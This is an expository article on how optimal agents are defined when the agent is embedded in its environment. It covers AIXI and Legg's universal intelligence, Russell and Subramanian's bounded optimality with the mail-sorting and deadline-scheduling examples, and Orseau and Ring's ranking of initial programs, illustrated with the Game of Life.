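# Optimality for embedded agents: choosing the program that gives the whole environment the highest expected value

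## Agents outside their environment and agents inside it

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its environment and acts on it to pursue a goal. An embedded agent is part of its environment. The environment stores the agent's program and memory, physically runs the program, and can alter or destroy the agent. Every robot and every animal is an embedded agent. The mathematical theory of ideal agents was developed around a simpler case, in which the agent is outside its environment and exchanges signals with it. The theory clearly defines the best possible agent for that case, but the definition does not carry over unchanged to embedded agents, and researchers disagree about what should replace it.

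### The standard definition of an optimal policy

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the agent and the environment as taking turns. The environment sends the agent a percept, and the agent sends back an action. The history is the record of everything sent so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. The environment is also a rule, which gives a probability for each next percept, given the history.

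Their example is a guessing game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads before the coins settle, keeping both coins if it is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so always guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round and always guessing "two" earns 25. These averages, which weight each outcome by its probability, are called expected values. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81 per cent of rounds and "always two" is the better policy, so a policy is good or bad only relative to an environment.

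In the game, the agent receives its reward as part of the percept. A utility function is more general because it assigns a number to each history, so it can depend on anything the history contains. Reward is the special case in which the utility of a history equals the last reward in it.

Someone who compares policies must also decide how much the distant future counts. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly learns to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on. Discounting settles such comparisons by giving each time step a weight, usually a shrinking one, so that the weights have a finite sum. Under geometric discounting, each step's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous step's.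 If that fraction is 0.95, a reward ten steps away keeps about 60 per cent of its value and a reward a hundred steps away keeps less than 1 per cent. The steady agent then wins, with a weighted average of 0.90 against 0.21. If the fraction is 0.999, the explorer wins by 0.94 to 0.90.

With these pieces in place, the optimal policy for an environment $\mu$ is

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t\, u(h_t)\right]$$

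From right to left in the formula, $h_t$ is the history up to time step $t$, $u(h_t)$ is the utility of that history, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount weight for step $t$. The sum adds up the weighted utilities over all time steps. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$, with $\pi$ and $\mu$ attached, is the average of that sum over all the histories that policy $\pi$ and environment $\mu$ can produce together, weighted by their probability. "Arg max over $\pi$" means "the policy for which this number is highest", and that policy is called $\pi^{*}$. In other words, the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected discounted utility. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a slightly stronger definition, which requires the policy to do as well as possible after every history and not only from the start. They note that such a policy always exists if rewards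 are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the agent has finitely many actions and percepts.

The same quantity has a step-by-step form, which Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, take as their starting point. In simplified notation, the value of policy $\pi$ after history $h$ is

$$V(\pi, h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h) \sum_{o} \mu(o \mid ha)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(hao) + V(\pi, hao)\big]$$

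The value of a policy is a sum over every action $a$ and percept $o$. Each term is the probability that the agent's policy $\pi$ chooses $a$, times the probability that the environment $\mu$ then returns $o$, times the sum of this step's discounted utility and the value of everything still to come.

### When the agent does not know its environment

Both formulas assume that $\mu$ is known. An agent that does not know its environment can use a mixture of candidate environments, each weighted by its initial plausibility. The universal distribution is the mixture that includes every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. (Strictly, it also includes lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approach from below.) The weight of an environment $\mu$ is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the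 length in bits of its shortest description for some fixed universal computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments get the most weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. As percepts arrive, weight shifts from candidates that predicted them badly to those that predicted them well. Ray Solomonoff devised this method of prediction in the 1960s and later showed that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever those are computable. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, takes this result as the benchmark for any theory of learning from inside a world.

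AIXI, the agent that Marcus Hutter built on this distribution, follows the policy that is optimal when the universal mixture replaces $\mu$ and reward is the utility. Hutter (2012) writes this definition in one line in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. At each step, AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions and percepts to the end of its lifetime. It takes the maximum over its own actions and the weighted average over the environment's percepts, then performs the first action of the best plan. No program can do this exactly. AIXI is only "limit-computable", meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Hutter therefore presents AIXI as a definition and a gold standard rather than an algorithm.

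Legg's intelligence measure turns the construction around, so that it scores any policy at all. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

which is the expected total reward $V$ of the policy in each computable environment, multiplied by the weight of that environment and summed over all of them. (They consider only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, which removes the need for a discount.) The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does well in one rather complex environment and badly elsewhere, and a crude learner that merely keeps a table of which action has paid off after which observation scores higher. AIXI has the top score more or less by construction, since value in a mixture is the weighted average of the values in its components. The ranking is less objective than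 it looks. The lengths $K$ depend on the choice of universal computer, and Leike and Hutter proved that under an unlucky choice AIXI comes arbitrarily close to the minimum score, while for any computable policy some choice brings it arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Most theorems about such agents also assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers and has a weight above zero. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what remains without this assumption. A Bayesian agent's predictions still fall short of those of the best hypothesis in its mixture by a total of at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's starting weight. But the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its picture of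 causes may be wrong. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume realizability.

### What this picture leaves out

Every definition so far represents the agent only as $\pi$, a mapping from histories to actions. The model has no symbols for where the agent's memory is stored, how long it takes to make a decision or how much heat it gives off, because nothing in the model depends on them.

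The model therefore needs a fixed channel. Soares describes an "impregnable separation" between agent and environment, with one slit that lets percepts in and another that lets actions out. Someone who opens the computer's casing and rewires a circuit uses neither slit, so the model cannot represent the event. The model also treats the agent as invulnerable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because its actions adapt to what it perceives but nothing that happens in the environment overwrites its policy. AIXI can learn that a blow to the computer comes before low reward, but Orseau and Ring point out that it cannot, even in principle, predict that its own source code will change. They warn that an agent with this limitation may tend towards very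 risky behaviour. Their earlier paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, lets the environment read and write the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal.

Finally, computation uses no resources in this model. Soares shows why that matters with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box that holds ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking the box requires reversing a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Suppose that two programs both choose to crack the box, one after a long search and the other because the answer was already in its memory. Their policies are identical, but the first program overheats and gets nothing, while the second gets all ten prizes. A definition that assigns value to policies must give both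 programs the same value, so it cannot rank the second above the first.

### An agent made of the same material as its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents modelled like AIXI "dualistic", and they illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant name four features that set agents like Emmy apart.

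An embedded agent lacks well-defined input and output channels. Alexei can treat the game as a function, imagine different button presses and pick the one with the best result. Emmy has no such function. Her action is itself a fact about the world, and since she takes only one, it is unclear what the value of the others refers to. A large world may also contain a second copy of Emmy with the same program and the same experiences, making it hard to say whether her decision controls one body or two.

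An embedded agent is also smaller than its environment. A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent that holds it, and no agent has room for that. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this limit. It places an automaton in an environment that can simulate any algorithm, and the environment's dynamics carry out every step of the automaton. The size of the automaton's finite internal state space sets an upper bound on its capacity.

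Realizability fails when an agent is smaller than its environment, and limiting AIXI's computation does not restore it. Soares considers a predictor that restricts itself to worlds that need at most some number $t$ of computing steps per turn. To consider them all, the predictor must itself run for more than $t$ steps per turn. Any world that contains it needs even more steps, so the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence. Unlimited computing power does not help AIXI either. Wyeth and Hutter observe that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, so a history that includes AIXI's own actions comes from a process outside that class. MIRI grants that a small agent could still know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions of its universe, but argues that it could work out the consequences only very roughly, whereas a Bayesian by definition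 knows everything that follows from each hypothesis.

The remaining two features concern the agent itself. It can reason about itself and improve itself, so it has to work out how to make only changes that help and how to keep its original goals through them. It is also made of parts similar to the rest of the environment, so problems can arise inside it, for example from a subroutine that pursues its own goal. Demski and Garrabrant treat the four features as connected. An agent can improve itself because it has parts, and an environment much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, which means there is no longer a clearly defined channel between agent and environment.

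The formula for $\pi^{*}$ compares policies while holding the environment fixed. This is impossible for an embedded agent, because putting a different program into the machine changes the environment itself from that moment on, including the bits in the machine's memory, the heat it gives off, and the chance that someone switches it off or rewrites it. Orseau and Ring propose to keep the arg max but apply it to initial programs, ranked by the expected value of everything the environment goes on to do. MIRI objects that this ranking takes the standpoint of a designer outside the universe. The proposal and its rivals are attempts to define "optimal" for an agent that is part of what is being valued.

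## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian ranked programs instead of policies before Orseau and Ring did, but they kept the agent outside its environment. Their 1995 paper, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defines the best agent as the best program that a given machine can run. They call such a program bounded optimal. Their definition accounts for computing time, which the definition of $\pi^{*}$ leaves out.

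### From the best action to the best program

Russell and Subramanian wanted to replace the ideal of perfect rationality, under which an agent maximises its expected utility at every instant. No real machine can do this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. In their account, AI research had settled for a weaker property, calculative rationality, under which a program eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started deliberating. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

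One repair, suggested by the statistician I. J. Good in 1971, is for the agent to maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility it loses by deliberating. For a chess program with a time limit on each move, this means examining whichever positions lead to the best move before time runs out. But working out which positions those are is also a computation, often harder than the original problem, and it uses up some of the same limited time.

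Russell and Subramanian therefore maximise over programs instead of judging single decisions, because designers control a machine's actions and computations only through the program that generates them. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) argues that rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because nobody can say what a machine should do when it cannot calculate what it should do. He says we can only ask which configuration of the machine would do best, on average, across the decisions it will face.

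Eric Horvitz had already used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987. His entry *Bounded optimality* distinguishes it from the heuristic approaches of Herbert Simon and James March. Simon's agents mostly deliberate until they find a solution that is good enough, whereas a bounded-optimal agent has the best program its hardware allows.

Game theorists had also found that the solution of a game can change when players choose programs instead of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If players with unlimited computation play a fixed number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium. Neyman stated in 1985, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis later proved, that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are finite automata and each has fewer states than an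 exponential function of the number of rounds.

### The definition

Russell and Subramanian distinguish an agent function from an agent program. An agent function gives an action for every possible sequence of percepts, like a deterministic policy. An agent program is the code that produces this behaviour when run on a machine. The machine, or architecture, $M$ works in fixed time steps. In each step it takes the newest percept and the program's internal state, executes a limited number of instructions, updates the internal state and outputs an action. The action may be null if the program is still working, so a slow program has a different agent function from a fast one that computes the same results.

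Every program $l$ that runs on $M$ implements one agent function, written $\mathrm{Agent}(l, M)$. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible on $M$ if some program that runs on $M$ implements it. Many agent functions are infeasible because no program that $M$ can run produces the right action at the right moment. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which requires only that some program eventually gives the right output.

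Running the program in an environment $E$ produces a history of the environment's states, and a utility function $U$ assigns a number to that history. The value of the program is

$$V(l, M, E) = U\big(\mathrm{effects}(\mathrm{Agent}(l, M),\, E)\big)$$

where "effects" stands for the state history that the agent function generates in $E$. The environment is deterministic in this version, so there is only one such history. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face can give each candidate a probability $p(E)$ and take the weighted average over the whole set $\mathbf{E}$, whose members are $E_1$, $E_2$ and so on:

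$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = p(E_1)\,V(l, M, E_1) + p(E_2)\,V(l, M, E_2) + \cdots$$

A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest average among all the programs that $M$ can run, a set written $\mathcal{L}_M$:

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The function $U$ applies to the states of the environment, whereas AIXI receives its reward through its percepts. This function defines the designer's problem, and the program need not represent $U$.

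If the maximum ranged over all agent functions instead, the result would be perfect rationality again. In tournament chess against human grandmasters, the ideal agent function always makes the move with the highest expected score. No program on a personal computer implements that function. A program that searches every line of play to the end would pick excellent moves, but it would lose on time. However, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but the set is finite, so at least one has an expected score that no other exceeds.

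That program does not have to calculate the ideal move or show that it is the best program. The designer compares programs beforehand, when the chess clock is not running, and the comparison may require far more computing power than $M$ has. The definition guarantees that an optimal program exists but gives no method for finding one. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot yet name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte PC.

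### Sorting mail against the clock

They could construct the optimal program for a simpler task, mail sorting. A machine scans the zip code on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. In their model, a program for this machine is a fixed sequence of ready-made reading procedures. Each procedure has a known running time and a known quality, which here is the probability that it picks the correct bin. When the machine receives a signal that the next letter is coming, it acts on the answer of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

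Their numerical example, applied to letters, has a quick procedure that takes 2 seconds with a quality of 0.2, a medium one that takes 5 seconds with a quality of 0.5, and a slow one that takes 7 seconds with a quality of 0.7. The values of four programs under three kinds of deadline are as follows.

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
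|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that, for any known deadline, the best program is the best procedure that finishes in time. They also prove that one procedure is enough when there is no deadline but each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount. The best program is then the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss due to its running time.

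A random deadline can make it worthwhile to run procedures in sequence. The program "quick, then medium" gives its first answer after 2 seconds and its second after 7. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5, which contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, which contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The total is 0.25, the same as the medium procedure alone. If the quick procedure took 1 second instead of 2, the sequence would be worth 0.30, more than any single procedure. The optimum also depends on the hardware. On a machine twice as fast, the slow procedure is worth about 0.46 and the medium one about 0.38.

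Longer lists of procedures allow an enormous number of sequences. Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always an optimal sequence that runs its procedures in increasing order of quality. This reduces the candidates for $n$ procedures to $2^n$, which is still about a trillion for 40 procedures. They then give a dynamic-programming method that builds the best sequence from the best shorter ones. Its running time grows in proportion to $n^2$ times the combined running time of all the procedures. If the 40 procedures take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, this product is about 1.3 million.

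They tested the method on a simulated sorter with 40 such procedures, each a neural network. They assumed that accuracy rises with running time, from 59 per cent after 1 second to 99 per cent after 5, and that letters arrive at random. A real sorter of the period used a single network on a chip. Performance peaked at about six letters a minute, where the optimal sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. When they made the gaps between letters more irregular but kept the average at 20 seconds, the optimal sequence performed almost as well as before, while the best single network fell behind.

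These programs are optimal only among sequences of the given procedures, a small part of what the chip could run. The designer must also know the running times, the qualities and the distribution of arrival times. Russell and Subramanian relax part of this requirement. They prove that if a learning algorithm finds procedures whose quality is within $\epsilon$ of the best available, and estimates their quality to within $\epsilon_q$, then with high probability the program the designer builds from them falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$.

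### Optimality up to a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality may be too demanding to support many general results, since a small change in the machine can change which program is best. Theorists who study ordinary algorithms avoid a similar difficulty by ignoring constant factors. They count sorting a list of $n$ items in about $n \log n$ steps as an advance, but not replacing one instruction with a slightly faster one. Russell and Subramanian allow agents a similar constant factor in the speed or memory of the machine.

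A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine that is faster by some constant factor $k$, it does at least as well as every rival program does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough:

$$\exists k, n_0 \;\; \forall l',\, n > n_0: \quad V^{*}(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \;\ge\; V^{*}(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $V^{*}$ is the lowest value a program obtains in any environment of complexity $n$, $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster, and $l'$ is any rival program. The same $k$ must work against all rivals. (There are also versions for memory and for average values instead of worst cases.) A program that satisfies the definition needs at most better hardware, not a better design, to match any rival. But the definition sets no upper limit on $k$, and Russell and Subramanian concede that an enormous $k$ would make the result unsatisfactory.

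Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine by a factor of $k$ rather than give the program $k$ times as long, because an agent program controls its own thinking time and a late answer may be worthless. For classical computing problems, a faster machine and more time are equivalent. In those problems, only correct answers have value, and they are worth more the sooner they arrive. They prove that a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal for such a problem exactly when it is an optimal algorithm in the usual sense, so the established theory of efficient algorithms is a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality.

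### Unknown deadlines

A program built for one distribution of deadlines may do badly under another. Russell and Subramanian therefore construct a universal program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal for a family of deadlines and time costs. They use a scheduling method that Russell and Zilberstein introduced in 1991 (*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, 2024).

The universal program runs programs one after another, each asymptotically bounded-optimal for a known deadline, and the deadline doubles each time. If the deadlines are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and each program uses all its time, the runs end after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. Just before 15 seconds, for example, the longest completed run is the 4-second one. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, give the general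 rule that at any time $t$ after the start-up period, the schedule has completed a run of length at least $t/4$. A machine four times as fast can do as much work in that run as the original machine could in time $t$.

Four is the lowest factor that any schedule can guarantee. If each run is $a$ times as long as the previous one, the factor is $a^2/(a-1)$, which equals 4 for doubling and 4.5 for tripling. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve 4. Angelopoulos and Kamali describe a schedule that uses a forecast of the deadline to reduce the factor to 2 when the forecast is exactly right, and still guarantees 4 when it is wrong. If the interruption comes even slightly earlier than forecast, the factor can return to 4.

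For the three reading procedures, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds are "do nothing", "quick", "quick" and "slow". The universal program runs these in order. On a machine four times as fast, it has the quick procedure's answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow one's after 2.75. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time up to 10 seconds, the universal program is worth about 0.55 on the faster machine, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of the gain comes from the hardware, since the slow procedure alone would be worth 0.58 on the faster machine. The universal program comes close to that value even though it is built without any information about when the deadline will fall.

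Russell and Subramanian prove that, in sufficiently complex environments, the universal program's worst-case answer is at every moment at least as good as that of any program in the family, each of which is built for a particular time pressure. The universal program needs a machine that is faster by a factor of $4k$, where $k$ is the largest factor that any of the component programs needs. The program must also stop at the right time. If the deadline is random, the proof requires a signal when it arrives, and they do not treat random deadlines without one. If the effect of delay is known in advance, as with a fixed cost per second, the designer must supply a target quality at which the program stops.

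### The machine outside the environment

In this theory, the machine is separate from the environment. The environment's next state depends on its current state and the agent's action. The machine's next internal state depends on the program, the current internal state and the percept. The machine receives only percepts from outside, so nothing in the environment can erase its memory, slow its processor or rewrite its program. It carries out its allotted computation in every time step, whatever happens in the environment. Orseau and Ring conclude that an agent separated from its environment in this way is immortal.

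$V(l, M, E)$ also depends on a program only through its agent function, so two programs that output the same actions at the same moments have the same value, however much computation each one does. In Soares's Heating Up game, bounded optimality can penalise the program that searches for the answer if the search makes it act late. But if the program with the answer already in memory waits and acts at the same moment, the two have the same value, even though the search produces heat. To represent that heat, the definition would need to include the machine in the environment, as Orseau and Ring did by making the environment compute the program.

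## The best initial program for a world that computes it

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained the proposal to rank initial programs. He considered a block of memory on a computer or robot in a realistic environment, and defined the best program as the initial setting of those bits that leads to the best expected future, by some measure of utility.

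Orseau and Ring reach this definition in four steps. They start from an agent that can rewrite itself, let the environment rewrite the agent too, then let the environment run the agent, and finally limit the length of the initial program.

### An agent that chooses its next program

The starting point combines bounded optimality with Legg's intelligence measure. The machine performs $\tilde{t}$ computing steps per turn and has $\tilde{l}$ bits of memory, which must hold both the program and any data it stores. On every turn, the program outputs an action and the program that will run on the next turn. If the program exceeds either limit, the machine substitutes default outputs.

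The program receives only the latest observation, so it can remember something only by writing it into its successor. For example, a program that counts visitors can output a copy of itself with the stored count increased by one. It can also output a completely different program, and the definition treats both changes alike.

The value of program $\pi_t$ after history $h$ is

$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(hao) + V(\pi_{t+1}, hao)\big]$$

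The step-by-step formula for an ordinary policy used the same policy at every step. Here the program chooses its successor $\pi_{t+1}$ along with the action $a$, and the value of all later steps is the value of that successor. The environment distribution $\rho$ replaces the known environment $\mu$. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the discount weights add up to 1, so the value of a program also lies between 0 and 1. No program can compute this definition, but the agent it selects is computable because it has to run on the machine.

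Such an agent can rewrite itself, but nothing else can rewrite it. The probability of the next observation depends on the agent's past actions, not on the programs it used to choose them.

### Code that the environment can overwrite

The next step, which Orseau and Ring call space embedding, puts the agent's code and memory into the environment. The program now only proposes its successor. The environment receives the proposal and produces the program that runs next, which may be the proposed one, an altered version of it, or nonsense. This rule covers both an engineer who installs more efficient code and a fault that flips a bit.

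A space-embedded agent can in principle predict such events, for instance that people will update its code when they give it new sensors. AIXI and the Gödel machine cannot. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that the new version is better. Orseau and Ring allow that outsiders could offer a Gödel machine new code along with a proof to check, but this doesn't cover changes that happen without the machine's approval.

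Once the environment can write into the agent's memory, observations no longer need a channel of their own. A camera image is a change to some of the agent's bits. Actions need no channel either, since the environment can read whatever the program leaves in its memory. The formula then contains only programs:

$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h')\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h'\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h')\big]$$

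Here $\pi'_t$ is what the current program proposes, $\pi_{t+1}$ is what the environment produces, and $h'$ is the history $h$ extended by $\pi_t$ and $\pi'_t$.

An environment that can write to an agent's memory can also falsify it. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Orseau and Ring, describes an environment that repeatedly lets the agent's record of the past grow, deletes half of the new entries, and changes the last remaining observation. The agent can check whether the record shows only actions it would have taken, but the falsified record always passes this test, even as the number of deletions grows without limit. A reliable clock would reveal the missing entries, but Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can still deceive some agents, including those that pursue reward.

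They also prove that every deterministic agent fails in some environments of this kind. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the environment records which one it presses on the second turn. Whenever the agent presses that button again, the environment gives no reward and resets the agent's memory to its state on the second turn. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it presses the same button forever and earns nothing. An agent that presses buttons at random earns the reward about half the time. In the dualistic setting, AIXI is both deterministic and optimal, so this result depends on the environment being able to change the agent's memory.

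Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, finds it more realistic to assume that part of the memory is secure. The agent can keep keys there for checking the rest of its memory, and protecting the secure part then becomes a means to its other goals. The definition of value needs no extra rule for this, because a program already has a higher value if guarding its memory leads it to histories with higher utility.

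The space-embedded agent is still outside its environment in one respect. A separate device with unlimited computing power runs its program and returns the output instantly, so the agent's computation takes no time and uses no energy.

### A world that also does the computing

The third step, space-time embedding, removes that device. The computer that runs the agent becomes part of the environment, and the environment's own dynamics carry out each step of the agent's program. Orseau and Ring stress that this is more than running both on the same computer. A simulated robot and a simulated room can share a computer as separate processes, each with its own allotted time, whereas a space-time embedded model has a single process in which the room's dynamics also carry out the robot's thinking.

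The formula changes only in the factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, which was the probability that the agent's program proposes $\pi'_t$. The environment now computes the program, so the environment distribution supplies this probability as well. The proposal is then only an intermediate state between $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t+1}$, so Orseau and Ring merge the two transitions into one distribution $\rho$, which gives the probability of each next state.

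The definition therefore no longer needs the time limit $\tilde{t}$, which set how much computing the machine does per turn because nothing else in the model did. The environment now determines that amount. If a chip slows down when it is hot and stops when the power fails, the probabilities of what happens next already reflect that. If a program takes too long to avoid a falling rock, the rock hits the machine while the program is still calculating, so no separate rule has to cut the program off. A program can also gain computing power by improving the device it runs on, an effect that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can predict or control.

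The criterion can also distinguish the two programs in Soares's Heating Up game. Their policies are the same, but they are different strings of bits, so $\rho$ can assign them different futures. Wyeth and Hutter describe the agent in this model as only a collection of bits on the environment's tape, and they grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness.

### The final equation

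If a designer may choose a program of any length, the best one may be infinitely long. For example, when looking up an answer is quicker than calculating it, each entry added to a table of stored answers can raise the program's value a little, and this may continue however many entries the table already has. Orseau and Ring therefore limit the initial program to $\tilde{l}$ bits, which in the real world is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to use. Hibbard adds that a finite environment would not need the limit.

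The complete definition is

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

In the first line, $\pi_1$ is the initial program and $\Pi^{\tilde{l}}$ is the set of all programs of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits. This set has fewer than $2^{\tilde{l}+1}$ programs, so at least one of them attains the maximum value.

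In the second line, $\pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ are the states that the environment produces step by step from the initial program. They belong to the larger set $\Pi$, whose programs have no length limit, so a 500-bit program may turn itself into a five-million-bit one if the environment has room. $\pi_{<t}$ stands for all the states before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes the state at step $t$. The factor $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment produces $\pi_t$, given the earlier states. The bracket contains the discounted utility of the history up to that point, plus the value of everything that follows.

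Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, shows that the recursion is unnecessary. In the notation used here, the value of an initial program is

$$V(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\,\sum_{t \ge 2} \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) \;\middle|\; \pi_1\right]$$

which is the average discounted utility of all the histories that can follow once $\pi_1$ is in place, weighted by their probability. (What it means to suppose that $\pi_1$ is in place is a separate problem.) For a dualistic agent, the corresponding average depends on both a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$. Here the designer chooses once, and $\rho$ covers the rest.

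### From the agent's bits to the whole environment

After the first step, $\pi_t$ need not be an agent, although the notation suggests that it is. Orseau and Ring point out that once the environment starts running the program, the boundary between the two may quickly blur or vanish. They suggest treating each later $\pi_t$ as the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates, which the designer can make as large as they like. If that part is the whole environment, $\pi_1$ is still a string of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits, but $\pi_2$ and all later states are complete states of the environment. The value of the program is then the expected value of the environment's whole history.

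One model they offer is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine is the environment, and one of its tapes initially holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other working memory, and the agent has no processor or interface of its own. Several agents can share one environment, each starting on a separate tape.

Their other model is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either live (on) or dead (off). *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the rules. A live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its eight neighbours are live. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and all other cells stay the same. These rules are enough to build logic gates, and from them a computer that can run any program. The initial program is a small pattern of cells. With $\tilde{l} = 100$, it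 could fill a ten-by-ten square, and the designer has about $10^{30}$ patterns to choose from.

Orseau and Ring first consider a utility function that equals 1 while a critical part of the pattern, which they call its heart, keeps its shape, and 0 afterwards. The best initial program is the one whose heart survives for the greatest expected number of steps, with each step weighted if there is discounting. Such a program is easy to find in an empty grid. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, because each of its cells has exactly three live neighbours and no cell around it has more than two, so a heart made of this block survives for ever.

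The task becomes hard when the surrounding cells may start in any state. Some may form gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can destroy the heart by hitting it. The best program must then avoid them. It may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently, if $\tilde{l}$ is large enough to allow a program that can do so. The definition does not explicitly require the program to learn or to protect the heart, and, as in bounded optimality, the program need not represent the utility function. The heart may also move away from the cells where it began.

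The rules of Life are deterministic, so all the uncertainty in this example comes from cells the designer cannot see. A cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. As *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* illustrates, its state two steps later depends on a five-by-five square of cells. After 100 steps the square is 201 cells wide and holds 40,401 cells. The paper also proves that the older picture is a special case, in which everything that can affect an automaton over some number of steps reaches it through its input cells. The automaton then behaves exactly like a policy that exchanges observations and actions with an outside world.

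In another of Orseau and Ring's cases, the utility function counts the live cells in the entire grid. (To keep utility between 0 and 1, the count needs rescaling, for example to the share of live cells in a finite grid.) The initial pattern's survival now has no value in itself. A pattern that breaks up after a few steps but sets off lasting growth scores higher than one that stays intact and leaves the rest of the grid empty.

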